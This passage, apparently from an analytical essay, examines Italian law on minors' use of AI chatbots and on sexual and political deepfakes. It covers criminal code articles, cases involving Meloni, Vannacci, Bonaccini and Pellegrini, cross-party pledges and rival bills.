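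Consent also does not make a chatbot safer. Montinaro (2025), in *L’accesso dei minori di età ai sistemi di Intelligenza artificiale*, asks whether consumer law adequately protects minors from manipulation and emotional dependence when they use generative AI. This matters especially for 14- to 17-year-olds, who can consent to the use of their data without a parent and whose main protection under Article 4 is an explanation they can understand. It also matters for younger children, because a parent who consents to a chatbot for homework help may not foresee that the child will start confiding in it. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

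An alternative is to regulate what chatbots do with children. In September 2026 the EU proposed that ChatGPT and similar systems should not form emotional bonds with minors, as Zazoom's *L’Ue mette nel mirino anche ChatGPT &co* (2026) reported. Butti's party attacked the proposal. Such a rule would put the burden on the companies that design the systems and would still protect a child whose parents had consented without much thought. Companies would still need to know users' ages, unless they applied the same limits to everyone.

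### When children appear in deepfakes, or make them

Minors are among the main victims of deepfakes, along with women and public figures, according to the privacy authority's annual report, summarised in MLex's *Deepfake tech providers must comply with GDPR, Italian watchdog says* (2026). For sexual images of minors, Italy already had a stronger law than Article 612-quater before 2025. Article 600-quater.1 of the criminal code, introduced in 2006, extends child pornography offences to "virtual" images made with pictures of people under 18, or parts of such pictures, when their quality makes unreal situations appear real.

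A fake nude of a 15-year-old based on her social media photo fits this description. Prosecutors don't have to prove that it harmed her, and they can proceed without a complaint. Making such an image and keeping it on a phone can also be a crime, whereas if the victim were an adult, Article 612-quater would apply only once the maker passed it on. An image of a child invented entirely by AI is a harder case, because the article on minors refers to images made using pictures of minors.

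Penalties are a third lower for virtual images than for real ones. Producing virtual images carries four to eight years in prison, and distributing them carries at most three years and four months. The new offence, Article 612-quater, carries up to five years, so it may allow a longer sentence for distribution even when the victim is a child, provided the prosecutor can prove unjust harm.

The person who makes the image is often a classmate. Under Article 97 of the criminal code, a child who was under 14 at the time cannot be criminally liable. For those aged 14 to 17, Article 98 allows punishment only if they were capable of understanding and controlling the act, and the judge must reduce the sentence. A juvenile court can also suspend the trial for a period of probation, which extinguishes the crime if it goes well.

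If a boy of 13 uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo, no court can convict him. His parents may have to pay damages under civil law unless they prove that they could not have prevented it. Although its text does not mention this, the consent rule might make it harder for parents who never asked which AI apps their son was using to show that they had supervised him properly, because the classmate's lawyer could point out that the law required their consent.

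For the girl, removing the picture is probably more urgent than damages. Under a 2017 law on cyberbullying, a victim over 14, or a parent, can ask a website or social network to take the material down, and can turn to the privacy authority if the material is still up after 48 hours. On 1 October 2025, nine days before the AI law took effect, the authority also used the GDPR to order restrictions on Clothoff, an app that produces fake nudes and belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands (Garante Privacy, 2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) considers the order a precedent for generative AI services. It applied only to Clothoff's owner, so a 13-year-old could still look for a similar app.

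## Deepfakes in Italian politics

Women in politics are also victims of sexual deepfakes. In October 2025, the month the deepfake offence took effect, police and prosecutors in Rome opened an inquiry into cFake.com, a website that published sexual images and videos of well-known women, some of them AI-made. LaPresse's *Deepfake, oscurato sito che diffondeva immagini sessuali di personaggi noti* (2026) lists Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein, the leader of the Democratic Party, among the victims, along with singers and athletes. In November 2025 a Rome court ordered the site's seizure, which the police carried out by blocking access from Italy. Its servers were in the United States, so the police also worked with Homeland Security Investigations, an American federal agency. The closure became public in June 2026.

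Article 612-quater is an imperfect fit for this site because it covers only fakes that can deceive, and the name "cFake" indicated that the material was false.

In May 2026 a fake photo of Meloni in her underwear spread on social media. She posted it herself and joked that its maker had improved her looks. Her advice was to "verify before you believe, and believe before you share", as L'Unione Sarda's *The fake photos of me in my underwear were taken by AI* reported. She also said she could defend herself but many others could not.

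Many other fakes of Meloni are scams. *Il problema di Giorgia Meloni con gli audio deepfake è decisamente reale* (Zitelli, 2026) describes a false television interview from 2025 in which she promised up to €30,000 a month to anyone who invested €250. Other fakes are political. In one video from the summer of 2026, she vowed in English not to allow Sharia law in Italy, something she never said. The video reached almost a million views on X.

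### Politicians who post fakes

Politicians have also spread fakes of their opponents. In November 2025 a deepfake showed Stefania Proietti, the president of the Umbria region, running from an angry crowd. Creatori di Futuro's opinion article *Deepfake al voto, l’Italia ha un’opportunità di leadership europea* says a politician made it, and also lists deepfakes of politicians from both right and left.

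Roberto Vannacci, a former general who leads the right-wing party Futuro Nazionale, has repeatedly used AI. In July 2026 a video posted on his Instagram account showed him as a Roman commander ordering the execution of his political opponents, tied up in an arena (Sky TG24's *Elezioni, patto Meloni-Schlein* (2026)). Days later, to promote a petition, he posted an AI video of President Sergio Mattarella pardoning Mario Roggero, a jeweller convicted of killing two robbers. The arena video was brutal, but nobody could take it for a recording of real events. The pardon video was more misleading, because only the president can grant a pardon and Mattarella had not done so.

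Vannacci was himself the subject of a deepfake in August. A clip showed him and Schlein laughing together at a reception, though Schlein said they had never met. Leonardo Pippa, a content creator, had made the video to demonstrate the risks of AI and posted it as part of a longer Instagram reel. According to Zazoom's *Il deepfake di Schlein e Vannacci beccati a ridere insieme* (2026), a ten-second extract then circulated without the warning about AI. Pippa publicly confirmed that the video was a deepfake, and Schlein repeated her call for parties not to use AI against each other in this way.

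In September Vannacci posted an image on Facebook of Matilde Siracusano, a government undersecretary from Forza Italia, at a table with a senator and a cake labelled "Calabria". Her partner, Roberto Occhiuto, governs that region. The image used a real photo of her but replaced the white T-shirt under her jacket with a black bra. She called it disgusting (il Giornale's *La forzista Matilde Siracusano “spogliata” dall’intelligenza artificiale* (2026)). Vannacci replied that people should look more carefully for someone to accuse (Italpress' *Foto ritoccata di Matilde Siracusano, Vannacci si difende* (2026)), and pointed to the website that had published the image first.

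That defence would help him only if he could credibly say that he didn't know the photo was altered, because Article 612-quater covers anyone who spreads a fake, whoever made it. Siracusano was ready to file a complaint, according to Domani's *Vannacci umilia ancora una volta le donne e rilancia Siracusano “spogliata”*. She has until late December 2026 to do so.

On 5 November Stefano Bonaccini, the president of the Democratic Party, posted a fake photo of Antonio Tajani, the foreign minister and leader of Forza Italia, wearing a "MAGA" cap, the emblem of Donald Trump's campaigns. The post was captioned "Never been Trumpians" and was still online two days later (Zazoom's *Bonaccini pubblica foto falsa di Tajani col cappellino Maga FI* (2026)). Press accounts don't identify who made the image or mention an AI label. Bonaccini later removed it at Forza Italia's request, but called it an ironic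 "meme" and noted that Tajani had held such a cap in public. Maurizio Gasparri, a Forza Italia senator, answered that Tajani had been offered the cap as a gift, never wore it and left it behind. Meloni said that freedom of expression "can never become a terrain for disinformation", according to il Giornale's *Bonaccini pubblica e poi cancella (su richiesta) una foto AI contro Tajani* (2026).

### A fake selfie under Article 612-quater

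Butti's own party, Fratelli d'Italia, made the most detailed attempt to apply the new offence to politics. In June 2026, during a public quarrel between Meloni and Trump, Marco Pellegrini of the Five Star Movement posted a fake selfie of the two. The accompanying text mocked Meloni for sinking ever lower and quoted Trump's remarks about her. Fratelli d'Italia's leader in the Chamber said Pellegrini should resign from Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Lucio Malan, the party's leader in the Senate, cited Article 612-quater and argued that prosecutors could act without a complaint, since the offence would be against a public authority because of her functions (Il Sole 24 Ore's *FdI against Pellegrini (M5S)*).

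Malan is probably right about the complaint. The prime minister is a public authority, and the post attacked her over relations with another government, which are part of her job. The fake underwear photo is different because it had nothing to do with her job. As leader of an opposition party, Schlein could not rely on the exception, so a prosecutor would normally need her complaint over the video with Vannacci. In practice the rule favours people in government, but it also takes the decision to prosecute away from them, because Italian prosecutors must pursue crimes that don't require a complaint, even if the minister would rather ignore the picture.

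The rest of the case is weaker. A selfie of two leaders who have often met looks plausible, so it could deceive people. But the case also requires that Pellegrini knew it was fake, and he might say he found it online and believed it. Riccardo De Corato, another Fratelli d'Italia politician, was more careful than Malan. In Milano Post's *De Corato (FdI), politica non diventi fabbrica dei falsi* (2026), he said that if Pellegrini's involvement was confirmed, someone would have to establish where the images came from, what their context was and whether users could take them for real.

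Damage to reputation should count as the harm the crime requires, at least on Fragasso's view of what the article protects, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the picture itself caused the damage. Trump's remarks were real, and the article doesn't cover written insults like Pellegrini's. A friendly selfie adds to the damage only if readers took it as proof that Meloni was courting a man who was insulting her. That is possible, but it seems a weak basis for a crime carrying at least a year in prison.

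Pellegrini could also invoke the right to criticise those in power. Under the Italian constitution, members of parliament are not liable for opinions expressed in the exercise of their functions. When they speak outside parliament, the Constitutional Court requires a link with parliamentary work, which a joke on social media might not have.

Article 612-quater contains no exception for satire. Italian courts let satirists exaggerate and distort, but not present an invented fact as true. The article's requirement that a fake be able to deceive has much the same effect, so it does not cover Vannacci's Roman video, however offensive the video is. Tajani's cap is a harder case because followers of Bonaccini who caught the irony would see a joke about Forza Italia's past enthusiasm for Trump, while other people could reasonably believe that Tajani had worn the cap. A court would have to judge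 the whole post, including the caption, and then find that showing him wearing a cap instead of holding one caused harm.

### Harm to an election

A deepfake can mislead voters without harming anyone in particular. In early 2026 the police published a photo of an officer injured during a demonstration in Turin. *Deepfake and politics, how the rules are in Italia and Europe* (Pace and Kniukstiené, 2026) reports that fact-checkers compared the photo with video of the attack and found that someone had altered it with AI. At the time, the government was finishing a security decree with measures in favour of the police. The alteration probably did the officer no harm, so Article 612-quater would be of little use, even if the picture influenced people's view of the decree. The article would also be of little use against the video of Mattarella, unless a court found that the false pardon had damaged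 him.

Article 294 of the criminal code comes closer to protecting the vote. It punishes anyone who uses violence, threats or deception to prevent another person from exercising a political right, or to make them exercise it against their will. The penalty is normally one to five years in prison, but Law 132/2025 raised it to two to six years when the deception uses AI.

If someone clones a mayor's voice and phones voters to say that polling day has moved, those who stay at home have lost their vote through deception. The article fits this case well, whether or not the mayor suffers any harm. A fake speech by a candidate is a harder case, because a voter who believes it and switches parties has still voted as she wished, though for a false reason. Courts have good reason to read the article narrowly, since treating that as voting against her will would also turn many ordinary campaign lies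 into crimes. The prosecutor would also have to show that the deception changed someone's vote, which is difficult because ballots are secret.

Picotti regards punishment in this area as almost entirely symbolic, and timing is another reason to agree with him. Creatori di Futuro points out that if a deepfake spreads on the last weekend before a vote, the trial will start months after the polls have closed. Longer sentences don't fix that delay, though they might do more to deter a politician with a career to lose than someone posting anonymously from abroad.

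### The pledges

In December 2025, ahead of the general election due in 2027, the fact-checking sites Facta and Pagella Politica presented an appeal, "Deepfakes and politics: together to say enough". They asked every party in parliament not to use deepfakes against opponents. According to Pace and Kniukstiené, they also asked the parties to declare any use of AI in their political communication. Pace and Kniukstiené note that the appeal is not binding and relies on pressure on parties' reputations. Creatori di Futuro reports that all parties signed, but Zitelli, writing for Facta, says that the Lega did not.

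In an interview with the newspaper Il Foglio in July 2026, Schlein proposed a similar commitment that parties would not use AI "to attribute invented words or facts to opponents". Meloni agreed the same day, telling the paper that she had raised the subject before anyone else (Cerasa (2026), in *Meloni dice sì al patto sull’AI di Schlein*). Schlein's wording leaves parties free to use AI for posters, translations or obvious caricature, although some headlines described the proposal as a ban on AI in the campaign.

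The record since then is poor. Pellegrini posted the selfie six months after the Five Star Movement signed the December appeal. Bonaccini's party had signed it too, and he posted the photo of Tajani less than four months after the party's leader proposed the July pact. Even if he meant it as a joke, the picture showed Tajani doing something he had not done. Forza Italia got the post removed through public pressure, much faster than it could have through a trial.

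OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Misrepresents Italian President in Political Campaign* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes Vannacci's video of Mattarella as a breach of a political pact. That is doubtful, because the July pact was between Meloni and Schlein, and in September Pagella Politica was still asking Vannacci's Futuro Nazionale whether it wanted to sign the earlier one. After the Siracusano image, Forza Italia appealed to all parties to keep AI out of the campaign (Savonanews' *Caso Siracusano-Vannacci, l'appello di Forza Italia ai partiti* (2026)). Vannacci refused, according to the headline of Il Messaggero's *'Stop alle immagini truccate'. Appello ai partiti, no di Vannacci*.

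### Meloni's appeal and her voice

On 20 September 2026 Meloni spoke at a festival of her party's youth wing. She said algorithms "can slander you but they cannot overwrite you" and warned that people around the world who dislike a strong Italy would use such tools in the coming campaign. She told the young activists not to assume that anything they saw in the months before the vote was true. *Moratoria contro i deepfake* (2026), il Giornale's report of the speech, adds the columnist's own call for a moratorium on deepfakes by all parties.

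Her advice is sensible, but voters who doubt everything may also doubt genuine recordings. A politician caught on tape can then claim that the tape is fake.

On 5 October Meloni applied to the EU's intellectual property office to register her voice as a trade mark. The application consists of a four-second recording in which she says "I am Giorgia Meloni" twice. The office was still examining the application three days later. The American singer Taylor Swift and the Italian singer Giusy Ferreri had taken similar steps.

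Zitelli reports three lawyers' differing views on how useful a trade mark is against deepfakes. Gianluca Statti, who handled the application, said that a trade mark would not stop deepfakes but would act as a deterrent. Carlo Blengino, a criminal lawyer, thought it would make more sense to rely on Article 612-quater when asking for urgent removal. Guido Scorza, a technology lawyer, replied in effect that platforms respond more readily to trade mark complaints than to other complaints.

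Scorza's point is practical and probably right for the fake investment adverts, which use Meloni's voice to sell something. But trade mark law mainly covers commercial use, so it is a poor fit for a fake political speech, and it is an odd remedy for the many people who, as Meloni said in May, cannot defend themselves. Other countries have also resorted to intellectual property law. In 2024 Lithuania's media regulator fined a former presidential candidate on copyright grounds over a television programme that he had dubbed into Russian with voices like the original speakers'.

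### The rival bills

The Democratic Party wanted a law specifically for campaigns. Its bill would have banned making or spreading AI-manipulated video, images or audio to deceive voters before elections and referendums. AGCOM, the communications regulator, would have supervised the ban, had unlawful content removed and fined platforms that did not comply. In the bill, as printed by the Camera dei deputati, the party supports its case by quoting a ruling by Romania's constitutional court that voters have a right to accurate information about candidates and that political use of AI must be transparent. The committee proposed that the Chamber reject the bill, according to the text published by the party's deputies (Deputati PD), and the bill did not pass.

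Noi Moderati, a small centrist party in Meloni's coalition, focused on anonymity. Its deputy Mara Carfagna presented a bill in September 2025, after that summer's scandal over sexual images. The party agreed with Europol's director that anonymity online is not an inalienable right and that platforms have a responsibility to give police the personal details of suspected offenders. It was particularly concerned about vulnerable minors. Its approach would help against anonymous scammers, but it was not needed to identify Pellegrini, Vannacci and Bonaccini, who all posted under their own names.

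Claudio Stefanazzi of the Democratic Party and others presented another bill in May 2026 to protect personal identity against AI-made images, audio and video (Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni per la tutela dell’identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini* (2026)). A separate bill in the Senate would create a "democratic shield" against foreign interference and disinformation in elections. Its focus on foreign interference matches Meloni's warning about hostile forces abroad, but Italian politicians posted most of the fakes that caused rows between the parties in 2026.

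When Butti discussed deepfakes in autumn 2025, he spoke of manipulated content in general rather than politics. He told Avvenire about a round-the-clock task force that would have addressed the same problem of speed as the Democratic Party's bill, but he did not explain who would decide what to remove.

Free speech makes that question difficult. Creatori di Futuro proposes that AGCOM should be able to order removal within 24 hours, with exceptions for satire and declared parody, and argues that voters who are deceived are not free. But an official would have only a day to decide whether a post like Bonaccini's was satire. A wrongful removal would deny the author his chance to make the point before the vote, while a deceptive post wrongly left up would mislead voters. Parliament elects AGCOM's members and the prime minister proposes its president, so the losing side would have reason to suspect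 bias. A quick appeal to a judge would reduce that risk, as would limiting removal to fakes that give false voting instructions or invent a candidate's words.
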